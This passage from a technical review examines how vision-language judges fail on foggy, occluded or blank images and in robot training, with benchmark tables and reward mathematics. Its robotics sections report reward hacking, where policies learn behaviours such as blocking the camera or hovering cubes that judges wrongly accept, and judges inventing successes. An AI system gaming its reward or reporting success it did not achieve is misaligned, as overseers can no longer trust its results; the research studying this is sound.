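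| GPT-4o, behaviour | 45.40 | 44.33 | 50.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prediction | 49.35 | 43.49 | 5.57 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, behaviour | 48.16 | 39.44 | 11.92 |
| InternVL2-8B, behaviour | 54.58 | 40.78 | 20.14 |
| Phi-3.5, behaviour | 37.89 | 49.13 | 39.16 |
| People, perception | 47.67 | 38.32 | – |
| People, behaviour | 69.51 | 54.09 | – |

GPT-4o's perception score barely fell when the images were corrupted, while people's fell by about 9 points. This comparison is rough, because Xie and colleagues tested people on only 15 of the 200 moments and only with multiple-choice questions, while the models' perception scores also include open questions. The behaviour questions give a fairer comparison because they are all multiple choice. On those, people's scores fell by 15 points and GPT-4o's fell by 1.

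The last column explains much of GPT-4o's apparent robustness. It scored slightly higher on perception without the image than with it, so there was no gain for corruption to remove. LLaVA-NeXT, by contrast, scored 36 points higher on behaviour with clean images than with none, and corruption removed about a quarter of that gain. For InternVL2, corruption removed 40% of the gain. These fractions are approximate, since a model without an image may decline to answer, and a refusal probably earns a low grade. Even so, the loss as a share of the gain is more informative than the loss alone, because it distinguishes a model that can cope with corruption from one that never used the image.

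The scores are also noisy. Phi-3.5 gained 11 points on behaviour when the images got worse, and it's hard to see why it would.

### Whose failure was it?

The benchmark's questions are partly to blame. In DriveLM-nuScenes, the dataset behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's movement said it was going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on this dataset got more than 90% of the multiple-choice perception questions right without any visual information. They chose a more balanced sample for DriveBench, but by their counts, slightly over half of the answers about the car's movement still have it going straight.

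The wording of the questions also makes guessing easier. One question asks how the object at position (480, 520) is moving. A VLM without the image reasoned that this point is near the centre of the frame, so the object is probably a vehicle on the road and probably going ahead, which was correct. The standard instructions also tell the models to choose one of the options, or to reply yes or no, and to explain their choice. They don't include an option for reporting that the object isn't visible.

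The grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives the response, the reference answer and, for some questions, a written description of the important objects. It doesn't receive the image, so it cannot detect an invented explanation that fits the reference. Its rubric rewards a correct answer, a coherent explanation and agreement between the two. Xie and colleagues also found that graders of this kind give different scores when the grading prompt changes.

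The grader cannot explain the whole result, though. Multiple-choice accuracy needs no grader, and on the perception questions it also stayed nearly unchanged for most models while human accuracy fell sharply. The original imbalance cannot explain everything either, since DriveBench reduced it. The remaining explanation is that the models produced plausible answers from general knowledge and clues in the text, whether or not the image supported them.

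Xie and colleagues report that the models could often recognise a corruption when asked about it directly, but didn't mention it otherwise. So the encoder can evidently lose the information about a pedestrian while still registering the fog. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer, because a judge that gives a confident verdict on a degraded image may still have information that the image is bad.

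DriveBench tested models from GPT-4o's generation, so its exact scores are a poor guide to current ones. It also offers indirect evidence about judges, because the corrupted images went to the models being tested, and the judge scored their answers without seeing the images.

### High scores for answers about hidden signs

Scores do fall in some experiments, which leaves open how far to trust the high scores that remain. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered parts of 30 UK traffic signs with an opaque rectangle, leaving between 10% and 100% of each sign visible. Four systems built on GPT-4o described each sign's meaning three times per image, producing 4,680 answers.

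Two judges, also GPT-4o, graded every answer against a written description of the sign. One gave a quality score from 0 to 10. The other decided strictly, yes or no, whether the answer meant the same as the description. The cases of interest are answers that the quality judge scored above 7 and the strict judge rejected.

| Part of sign visible | Answers | Scored above 7 | Of these, rejected | Rejected, as share of high scores | Rejected, as share of all answers |
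|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 217 | 47 | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| 80% | 720 | 319 | 102 | 32.0% | 14.2% |
| 70% | 720 | 283 | 78 | 27.6% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 720 | 205 | 56 | 27.3% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 720 | 54 | 34 | 63.0% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 720 | 66 | 36 | 54.5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 720 | 37 | 20 | 54.1% | 2.8% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the quality judge is most reliable when the sign is almost completely hidden. That column is the product of two quantities:

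share of all answers = share scored above 7 × share of those rejected

With 80% of the sign visible, 44.3% of answers scored above 7 and 32.0% of those failed the strict check, so 14.2% of all answers scored high and failed. With 10% visible, 5.1% scored above 7 and 54.1% of those failed, which is 2.8% of all answers. The overall share fell because high scores became rare, even though each high score became less trustworthy. An overseer who keeps every answer scored above 7 needs the failure rate among those answers, which is in the second-to-last column. When 30% of the sign or less was visible, 90 of the 157 high-scoring answers failed the strict check.

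It would be natural to infer that occlusion made the quality judge worse at spotting bad answers, but the same numbers point the other way. At full visibility, 170 high-scoring answers passed the strict check, so at most 190 of the 360 answers can have failed it. The quality judge scored 47 of those above 7, which is at least 25%. At 10% visibility the equivalent figure is below 4%, even on the assumptions least favourable to the judge. (About 142 answers in the whole study passed the strict check with scores of 7 or lower. If all of them were at 10% visibility, 561 answers there would still have failed, and only 20 of those scored above 7.)

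The quality judge gave high scores to a smaller share of the bad answers when the sign was hidden, presumably because they were more obviously bad. But its high scores became less trustworthy, because almost none of the answers were good. Similarly, when a disease is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Fog can therefore make a judge's high scores less reliable even if the judge doesn't change, because the policy is right less often.

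The strict judge is too strict, which inflates the rejection rates. One of the researchers checked 49 answers by hand, accepting 17 that the judge had rejected and rejecting none that it had accepted. For example, the judge rejected "reduce speed and proceed with caution" when the reference told drivers to slow down until they could stop immediately. Occlusion may well make answers vaguer, in which case the judge would wrongly reject more answers about hidden signs, and this would explain part of the rise. The high-scoring groups at low visibility are also small, with 37 to 66 answers each, and many of those answers concern the same sign.

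Noe and colleagues describe both judges as comparing an answer with the reference text, and mention no image input. The rectangle therefore affected the judges only through GPT-4o's answers. The rubric for the hand check also rewarded guessing, because a refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer scored 3 or 4 if it was reasonable given the visibility.

### A judge that does receive the fog

*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the degraded image. A small neural network marks the power lines in drone photographs. GPT-4o then receives the marked photograph and returns a quality score from 1 to 5, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation. Such a judge is meant to monitor the network in the field, where nobody has labelled the true lines.

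Hossain's team added simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow and sun flare to the photographs. To test the judge's stability, they ran it five times on each photograph and counted how often all five runs gave the same result. They also measured how far its scores fell relative to the clean photographs at three levels of severity.

| Condition | Same score in all five runs | Same confidence in all five runs | Average fall in score, mildest to most severe |
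|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.11% | 70.05% | – |
| Rain | 82.95% | 58.53% | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Snow | 78.80% | 43.78% | 0.70 to 0.96 |
| Fog | 90.78% | 33.18% | 3.12 to 3.12 |

The judge's scores were most consistent in fog. Hossain and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because the network often missed most or all of the power lines in fog, so the judge received pictures with hardly any marks and gave them uniformly low scores. A clean picture may show several lines, some faint or partly hidden, so the judge's scores can vary more from run to run.

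High agreement between runs is no evidence that the verdicts are right, because a judge that scored every foggy picture 1 regardless of its content would give identical scores on every run. Average confidence, by contrast, fell by about 0.73 in fog and also varied much more from run to run, so how stable the judge appears depends on whether the overseer looks at its verdicts or its confidence.

The fall in score is also hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average fall of 3.12 means that clean pictures averaged at least 4.12 and foggy ones at most 1.88. The largest possible fall is 4, so after the mildest fog setting, scores had little room to drop further at the two stronger settings. The judge's scores clearly do not stay high regardless of what happens to the picture.

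But fog changed both the photograph and the marks on it, so the low scores may show that the judge detected missing lines, or that it gives low scores to anything foggy. A tester could check by drawing the correct marks on a foggy photograph. If the judge assesses the marks, and enough of the lines are still visible, it should score this version higher than the nearly empty one. The dataset includes hand-drawn outlines of the true lines, so the tester could also check whether the score tracks the network's real errors. Hossain's team report neither comparison. Their results show that the judge's scores change in bad conditions, but don't measure how accurate those scores are.

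### Seeing less, or accepting more?

A judge's scores may change on a degraded image because the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become more or less willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two causes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to 14 judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*.

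JUPE, the benchmark from Cai's team, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures likely to provoke hallucinations. The judge receives the image, the question and one proposed answer, but no reference answer. It rates the proposed answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the first two ratings count as a rejection. In the main set, 96 of the proposed answers are wrong and 84 are right. The team kept each answer fixed and varied whether a plausible explanation came with it.

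Two measures come from the rejection rates. Write W for the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R for the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and smaller shares give negative values. Then

discriminability d′ = z(W) − z(R)

criterion c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Discriminability is 0 when a judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and rises as the judge separates them better. The criterion is 0 when the judge has no bias towards accepting or rejecting, and negative when it leans towards accepting.

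Without explanations, the 14 judges rejected on average 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. Since z(0.424) = −0.19 and z(0.233) = −0.73, discriminability (d′) is 0.54 and leaning (c) is −0.46. A judge with the same d′ and no leaning toward accepting or rejecting would be correct about 61% of the time. The questions are hard, and the judges themselves answered only 52% of them correctly on average.

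| Condition (14 judges) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |

The last two columns are calculated here from the average rates. Cai and colleagues calculated each judge's values first and then averaged them, which gives slightly different numbers but the same pattern. Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but had no clear effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy barely changed because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

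The judges' strictness depended on what the explanation said. Generic filler text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. This effect closely resembles the informativeness bias described earlier, except that here the judge considers a single answer and only the supporting text changes.

### Blank, compressed and noisy pictures

Cai's team then replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges. They also tested nine judges on images with heavy JPEG compression (quality 5 on a scale that normally goes up to 100) and on images with added random noise. The values of d′ and c are again calculated from the average rates.

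| Image and text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11 judges** | | | | |
| Real image | 42.6% | 25.9% | 0.46 | −0.42 |
| Blank image | 59.9% | 54.3% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Real image, plain explanation | 25.7% | 12.8% | 0.48 | −0.89 |
| Blank image, plain explanation | 37.1% | 29.6% | 0.21 | −0.43 |
| **9 judges** | | | | |
| Clean image | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.53 | −0.49 |
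| JPEG compression | 44.4% | 24.4% | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Noise | 42.5% | 23.6% | 0.53 | −0.45 |

A blank image removed most of the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as it should. When no explanation was given, it also made them reject more answers, over half of the total. Scores therefore don't always stay high when the image is degraded.

Adding a plausible explanation cancelled most of this caution. With a blank image and an explanation, c was −0.43, almost the same as with a real image and no explanation. The judges were about as willing to accept an explained answer without the image as an unexplained answer with it. This is the strongest evidence here that models use text to make up for a missing image, and it comes from models acting as judges.

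The averages combine very different judges. Given a blank image and a plain explanation, Gemma 3-27B accepted 88.5% of the wrong answers, while Qwen3-VL-32B accepted only 16.7%. But Qwen3-VL-32B also rejected 81.0% of the right answers, so it was rejecting most answers whether or not they were correct. That is arguably the best response a judge can give without a picture when the scale has no "cannot tell" option. It would still be a poor reward signal, because most of a policy's correct answers would be rejected during training along with the wrong ones.

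Compression and noise had almost no effect on discriminability, which was 0.53 on clean images, 0.55 with compression and 0.53 with noise. The criterion moved slightly towards rejection. Explanations swayed the judges about as much on degraded images as on clean ones. A plain explanation lowered the rejection of wrong answers by about 16 points on clean images and about 18 on degraded ones.

This result may mean that the judges are robust to compression and noise, or that the questions don't depend on the lost detail. For instance, a judge should still be able to tell whether a chart's highest bar is red after strong compression, but might miss a distant figure on a crossing. A human baseline like the one in DriveBench would help distinguish these explanations, but the degraded-image results don't include one. The tests also didn't cover fog or darkness. The nine judges didn't include GPT-5.4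 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest in the main experiment, and the commercial models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

Cai and colleagues tried a remedy that shows why it is worth separating the two measures. They added a sentence to the prompt telling ten judges to be conservative about accepting an answer. When the answers came with step-by-step reasoning, the judges rejected more of the wrong answers (30.8%, up from 24.1%) but also more of the right ones (13.7%, up from 9.8%). The instruction made the judges more reluctant to accept answers, moving the criterion from −1.00 to −0.80, but no better at telling right from wrong, as discriminability stayed at 0.59. In fog, a similar instruction might stop a judge from accepting an invented pedestrian, but it would probably make the judge reject some real ones too.

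## What happens when the scene is new and a robot learns from the verdicts?

Most of the evidence on how judges handle unfamiliar scenes and cameras comes from robotics, where laboratories differ in their robots, rooms and camera positions. Many laboratories now use a learned judge, which receives an instruction, such as "put the cube in the tray", with a video or a few frames of the robot's attempt, and returns a verdict on how the attempt went. If the robot's controller learns from these verdicts, the judge's mistakes also affect what the robot tries next, which changes the images the judge receives later.

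### Unfamiliar robots, rooms and cameras

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robot. Each model graded the end of the robot's attempt in each video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person verified the correct grade for every video. The mean error is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one.

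| Judge | Mean error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

If all five grades were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The averages are clearly better than that, but errors varied widely across the collections of videos that make up the benchmark. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection and 1.366 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.491. Even RoboReward 8B, the best judge overall, had an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. The collections differ in robot, room, camera and task, so these results can't show which difference caused the errors.

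RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B fine-tuned on about 45,000 graded videos. Those videos came from the same collections as the test videos, although the developers kept the task descriptions separate. RoboReward's lead is therefore mostly on new tasks in familiar surroundings.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested transfer more severely. It gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and had 13 judges decide whether each succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. It also compared five specialist judges with the general models they were trained from.

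| Specialist judge | Its score | Score of the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Specialized training made all five models less accurate. Guardian nearly tied with the general model it was built on only because the test includes two of the sources it was trained on. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and the general model scored 0.639. The drop is more severe than the one Li, Wen and colleagues found when they tested reward models on unfamiliar datasets.

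A published accuracy score can hide a judge's bias toward one verdict. RoboFAC-7B has a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample of the same data, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. An overseer who trusted the published figure would have deployed a judge that labels almost every attempt a failure.

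The best judge in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No judge scored above 0.60 on contact-intensive assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues argue that the evidence needed for a verdict matters more than the type of robot or task. Judges do well when an object visibly moves to the wrong place and badly when the outcome depends on contact, which may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

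That conclusion rests partly on informal inspection, but a further experiment gives it some support. A model marked the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome, and Gemini 3 Flash then judged only that part. Its score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, because cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, the score rose from 0.567 to only 0.591, so enlarging the evidence was not enough for the judge to interpret it correctly.

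### Success as the default answer

When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges seemed to lean towards "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in their comparison, and found that it often mentioned the doubtful point but the verdict didn't account for it. In one example, three cameras filmed a robot trying to pick up grapes. From one angle the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

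Longer reasoning did not prevent these errors. Gemma wrote an average of about 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because there was more to discuss in the harder attempts.

The evidence that judges generally lean towards reporting success is weak. The inspection followed no fixed protocol and covered mainly one model, and Navasardyan and colleagues say it does not support a statistical claim. On 30 scripted kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% and RoboReward 8B recognised none, which fits a lean towards success. But that set contains no successes, so it can't distinguish a judge with this lean from one that has poor perception. RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 because it leans towards reporting failure.

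### Hiding the decisive view

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots working on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and whether each camera showed enough to judge that part.

The strongest judges were good at comparing finished attempts. When several attempts at a task differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. This accuracy is enough for some filtering and selection.

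Following progress during an attempt was much harder. This test measures whether the judge's score rises and falls with the true state of the task. An F1 score for each direction combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the judge detected, and the final measure is the average of the two F1 scores. About nine in ten changes are rises, so a judge that always predicted "rising" would get about 0.47.

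Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of the view by scoring each judge on the same moments filmed by two cameras, one that showed enough to judge and one that did not. The robot's behaviour and the correct answer were therefore the same in both views. The general VLMs below received the whole video in order.

| Judge | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
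| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.572 | 0.450 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| LRM-8B | 0.158 | 0.215 |

Every judge except SOLE-R1-8B and LRM-8B got worse. Most of the reduced views still showed part of the task, so hiding it completely would probably cause larger drops.

A few cameras showed nothing useful. Most judges still reported progress on these videos when they compared two moments at a time. General VLMs that received the whole sequence kept their scores nearly constant, which is sensible when there is nothing useful to see. Model quality can't fully explain the difference, because the researchers queried the same seven VLMs both ways. The way a developer presents the video can therefore determine whether a judge reports progress that the video doesn't show. Wording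 may matter too, and another benchmark, RoboRMBench, tests whether scores stay consistent when the instruction is paraphrased.

The judges had no way to mark the evidence as insufficient, so when it was, the sensible response was to leave the score unchanged. The scoring method counts an unchanged score as an error whenever the hidden state changed. Some of the losses in the table may therefore come from judges that withheld credit because they lacked evidence.

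Extra cameras helped when the judge had a separate input for each one. With all five such judges, a reduced view plus two other cameras gave better results than the sufficient view alone.

### When errors weaken a reward and when they reverse it

Whether a judge's errors ruin training depends on which answers they favour. Suppose a policy learns to answer questions about the crossing, and the judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. The useful part of the signal is the reward gap:

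gap = P(accept a right answer) − P(accept a wrong answer)

A perfect judge has a gap of 1. Now let the judge flip its verdict at random with probability e, whatever the answer. It accepts right answers with probability 1 − e and wrong ones with probability e, so

gap = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With 10% of verdicts flipped, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is 0.8, and with 20% it is 0.6. Right answers earn more on average until half the verdicts are flipped, so the reward still pushes the policy in the right direction, though the policy needs more examples to learn.

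Real judges make the two kinds of error at different rates. If a judge rejects right answers at rate e₁ and accepts wrong ones at rate e₂, the gap is 1 − e₁ − e₂, which is negative when the rates add up to more than 1. The rejection rates that Cai and colleagues measured give an average gap of about 0.17 with real images and 0.06 with blank ones, so those judges would have provided a weak reward even in good conditions.

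A positive average can also conceal a reversal in fog. Imagine a judge with a gap of 0.8 on clear frames. On foggy frames with a pedestrian on the crossing, it accepts the right answer 20% of the time and "the crossing is empty" 70% of the time, so the gap there is −0.5. If these frames make up a tenth of the training set, the overall gap is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67

The average looks good, but the policy also sees the fog, so it can learn to report pedestrians in clear frames and to say that the crossing is empty in foggy ones. When the fog hides everything, the policy can't tell whether a crossing is empty, so it learns whichever answer the judge accepts more often in fog, and "cannot tell" gets no reward unless the judge accepts it.

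### What cancels within a group of answers

GRPO, described earlier, computes each answer's advantage by normalising its reward against the others in its group. If fog changes every reward in a group from r to k × r + b, with k positive, k and b cancel out of the advantage. A judge that lowers every reward for a foggy image by the same amount, or shrinks the gaps between them by the same factor, therefore trains the policy as it would in clear weather.

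Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in practice in *Perception-R1*. They added a reward for describing an image correctly to the usual reward for a correct final answer. When they varied the added reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the trained models performed about equally well. They attribute this to the normalisation, which removes the weight whenever the other rewards are the same across a group.

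Random flips do not cancel, because they add variation of their own to the group. Write p for the share of answers that are right and q for the share the judge accepts. In a large group, the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is

(1 − 2e) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If the judge flips 20% of its verdicts, this difference is 60% of what a perfect judge would give when half the answers are right, but only 41% when a tenth are right. The same flip rate therefore reduces the difference more when the policy is usually wrong, as it may well be in fog.

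When every answer in a group is wrong, a perfect judge scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge with a 10% flip rate has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of eight wrong answers. A single accepted answer would receive an advantage of about 2.6. If the flips are independent, the wrongly accepted answers vary from group to group, so their effects tend to average out. If the judge repeatedly gives the more detailed wrong answer a higher score, it shifts the policy in the same direction every time, and subtracting the mean doesn't correct this.

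This cancellation protects robots less. Answers to a question about a photograph all share one image, but each robot attempt produces its own video. If the judge scores attempts too high whenever the gripper blocks the camera, an attempt that blocks the camera gets a better score than one that doesn't, and the robot can learn to block it.

### Random errors against repeated ones

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested this difference in simulation. A robot arm tried to place a small cube on another cube or in a tray, and a VLM judged the final image. After each round of 100 attempts, the researchers refit the controller to the attempts the judge accepted. They tested every combination of two judges (Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.8-27B), two tasks and two camera positions, for a total of eight settings.

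When the simulator selected the true successes, the robot eventually succeeded 97.0% of the time. With random errors at the rates the researchers had measured for the judge beforehand, success fell only slightly, to between 94.6% and 96.4%. With the judge's actual verdicts, it ranged from 75.6% to 96.4%, so the judge's own errors sometimes reduced success much more than random errors did.

This first comparison isn't quite fair, because a judge's error rates can rise as the robot's behaviour changes. Guan and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, shuffling the judge's verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. Each round kept the same numbers of correct and mistaken acceptances, but the mistakes were no longer concentrated on particular images.

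The largest difference came from Qwen3-VL-8B judging the tray task through a low camera in front of the tray. When the robot learned from the judge's own verdicts, it left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of its final attempts and succeeded in 75.8%. With shuffled verdicts, it left the cube there in 1.2% and succeeded in 92.8%. From this angle, the judge tended to accept cubes lying behind the tray, so it kept rewarding the robot for putting them there.

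The effect was clear in four of the eight settings and unresolved in the others, with only five runs in each. In the earlier round of experiments, Guan and colleagues tracked the failures they expected the judge to miss. Training on the judge's verdicts reduced these failures in six of seven settings, though by less than training on the truth did. In the seventh, the tray setting just described, they became more common than before training, by 7.8 percentage points.

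*Perception-R1* provides a parallel from question answering, where the judge is a text model that checks whether the policy's response includes each fact on a written list about the image. Before training, the policy scored 47.4% on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. Training with a smaller judge of 7 billion parameters lowered the score to 46.1%, while the same training without any reward for perception raised it to 53.0%. The small judge's rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to earn reward without doing the task better. Independent random errors in the judge's verdicts would mostly have slowed learning, so the judge probably made repeated errors that the policy could exploit.

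A policy trained with a larger judge that receives the image itself averaged 51.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for the text judge and 51.7% for training without a perception reward. The 0.7-point gap between the image judge and no perception reward is too small to mean much, but giving the judge the image clearly didn't make its reward more reliable than checking against written facts.

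### Robots that learn from a judge alone

Reward hacking is a greater danger when a robot starts with random movements and has no other source of reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. Its judge, also called SOLE-R1, compares recent video frames, writes out what has changed and then estimates progress. The robot learned to succeed at least half the time on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as its judge, but on only 7 with GPT-5.

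To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared the success the judge reported with the success the robot achieved. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, the judge often reported high progress while the robot had achieved almost nothing. SOLE-R1 more often recognised that the robot was failing, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to show the robot how to improve. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and classified the judge's main error in each failure:

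| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a contact or other brief change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Invented a success | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 attempts are divided among several judges, so each percentage is based on few cases, and SOLE-R1's developers classified the attempts themselves. The pattern is still large and plausible. The general models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a successful grasp. A robot in training can find behaviors that trigger these mistakes and repeat them. SOLE-R1 usually gave little credit when the view was unclear. This prevented the problem but also denied the robot reward for promising near misses.

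SOLE-R1 resists reward hacking partly because its training data include failed attempts, made by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version on only expert attempts and reversed clips, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model had not learned enough about failures that resemble success.

Despite its caution, SOLE-R1 ranked finished attempts poorly. In Liang and colleagues' test, the correlation between its final scores and the true order was only 0.196, compared with 0.695 for GPT-6.1 Sol. An overseer could reasonably choose one judge for training a robot from scratch and another for selecting the robot's best attempts.

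A robot that already has some skill may tolerate a less cautious judge. In the RoboReward study, Lee and colleagues took a real robot arm whose controller had learned from demonstrations and trained it further on two new tasks. They compared rewards from a person with rewards from two judges:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5% | 10% |
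| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the person and RoboReward 8B on the first task is five attempts. The judges rank in the same order here as on the RoboReward benchmark, and in simulation Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the robot it trained. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark therefore helps predict a robot's success, but doesn't guarantee it in harder conditions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, where robots began with random movements, RoboReward achieved almost nothing outside one set of simulated tasks.

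A robot's success rate can also rise while it does more of what the judge fails to punish. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a benchmark in which training against a fixed judge increased both the robot's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the second increase.

### Better policies leave harder failures

A fixed judge can get worse at catching failures even when none of its mistakes enter training. Guan and colleagues showed this with the tray task, using the simulator's ground truth to select every training example. Verdicts from the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, were recorded but did not affect what the robot learned.

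The relevant failure is a hover, where the robot holds the cube above the tray floor and never releases it. The low front camera shows the gap beneath the cube when the cube is above the tray's rim, but the tray can hide that gap when the cube is below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 images of hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 images of hovers below it.

The main experiment compared an untrained controller, one refitted to all its attempts, and one trained on true successes. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

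| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training made the system safer overall, since accepted hovers fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But the judge missed half of the hovers that remained, up from about a third. The two results fit together because, within each run,

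accepted hovers per attempt = hovers per attempt × share of hovers accepted

The first factor fell so far that it outweighed the rise in the second.

The judge had not changed, and its acceptance rates for hovers at a given height barely changed. In the pooled counts, it accepted 86% of the untrained controller's hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. After the controller was trained on true successes, the figures were 90% and 5%. Had the rates stayed at 86% and 6%, the larger share of low hovers alone would have raised overall acceptance from 31% to 48%, close to the 49% in the pooled counts. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift. It is a visual distribution shift caused by the policy's own learning, while the camera, room and lighting stay the same.

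It is unclear how often this happens outside the experiment. Refitting without any selection raised the share of accepted hovers by about 10 percentage points, so part of the effect came from the mathematical form of the controller. That controller also used the same height settings for releasing a cube and for holding it, so learning to release cubes lower probably lowered the remaining hovers too. A robot controlled by a neural network might not link the release and holding heights. The main result also comes from only one judge, one task and one camera.

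Still, an overseer can't assume that a judge's miss rate will stay the same after training. Testing the judge on a fresh sample of the trained policy's failures would show the change. Extra test images near the boundary of success, such as cubes just below the rim, could expose the weakness before training begins. In this setting, the only hovering cubes in Guan and colleagues' original test images were above the rim, so the judge appeared to have no blind spot.

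They also compared two ways to protect training from the judge's errors. Requiring a second camera view to confirm each acceptance brought final success to between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings. In the setting where cubes ended up behind the tray, success rose from 75.6% to 94.0%. Requiring a higher score from the same view helped in several settings, but it lowered success from 91.4% to 72.8% when Qwen3-VL-8B judged stacking from the low camera. The stricter threshold rejected about two thirds of the genuine successes in the researchers' test images, which left the robot with far fewer good examples to learn from.

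## How does driving research measure robustness to bad weather, and what has it found?

The robots described above saw different pictures because their own behaviour changed. Weather changes pictures whatever the policy does. To measure its effect, driving researchers typically take test images with known answers, damage them by a stated amount and run the same model on them again. Their results come mostly from object detectors, but a tester could adapt the method slightly for judges.

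### From ImageNet-C to nuScenes-C

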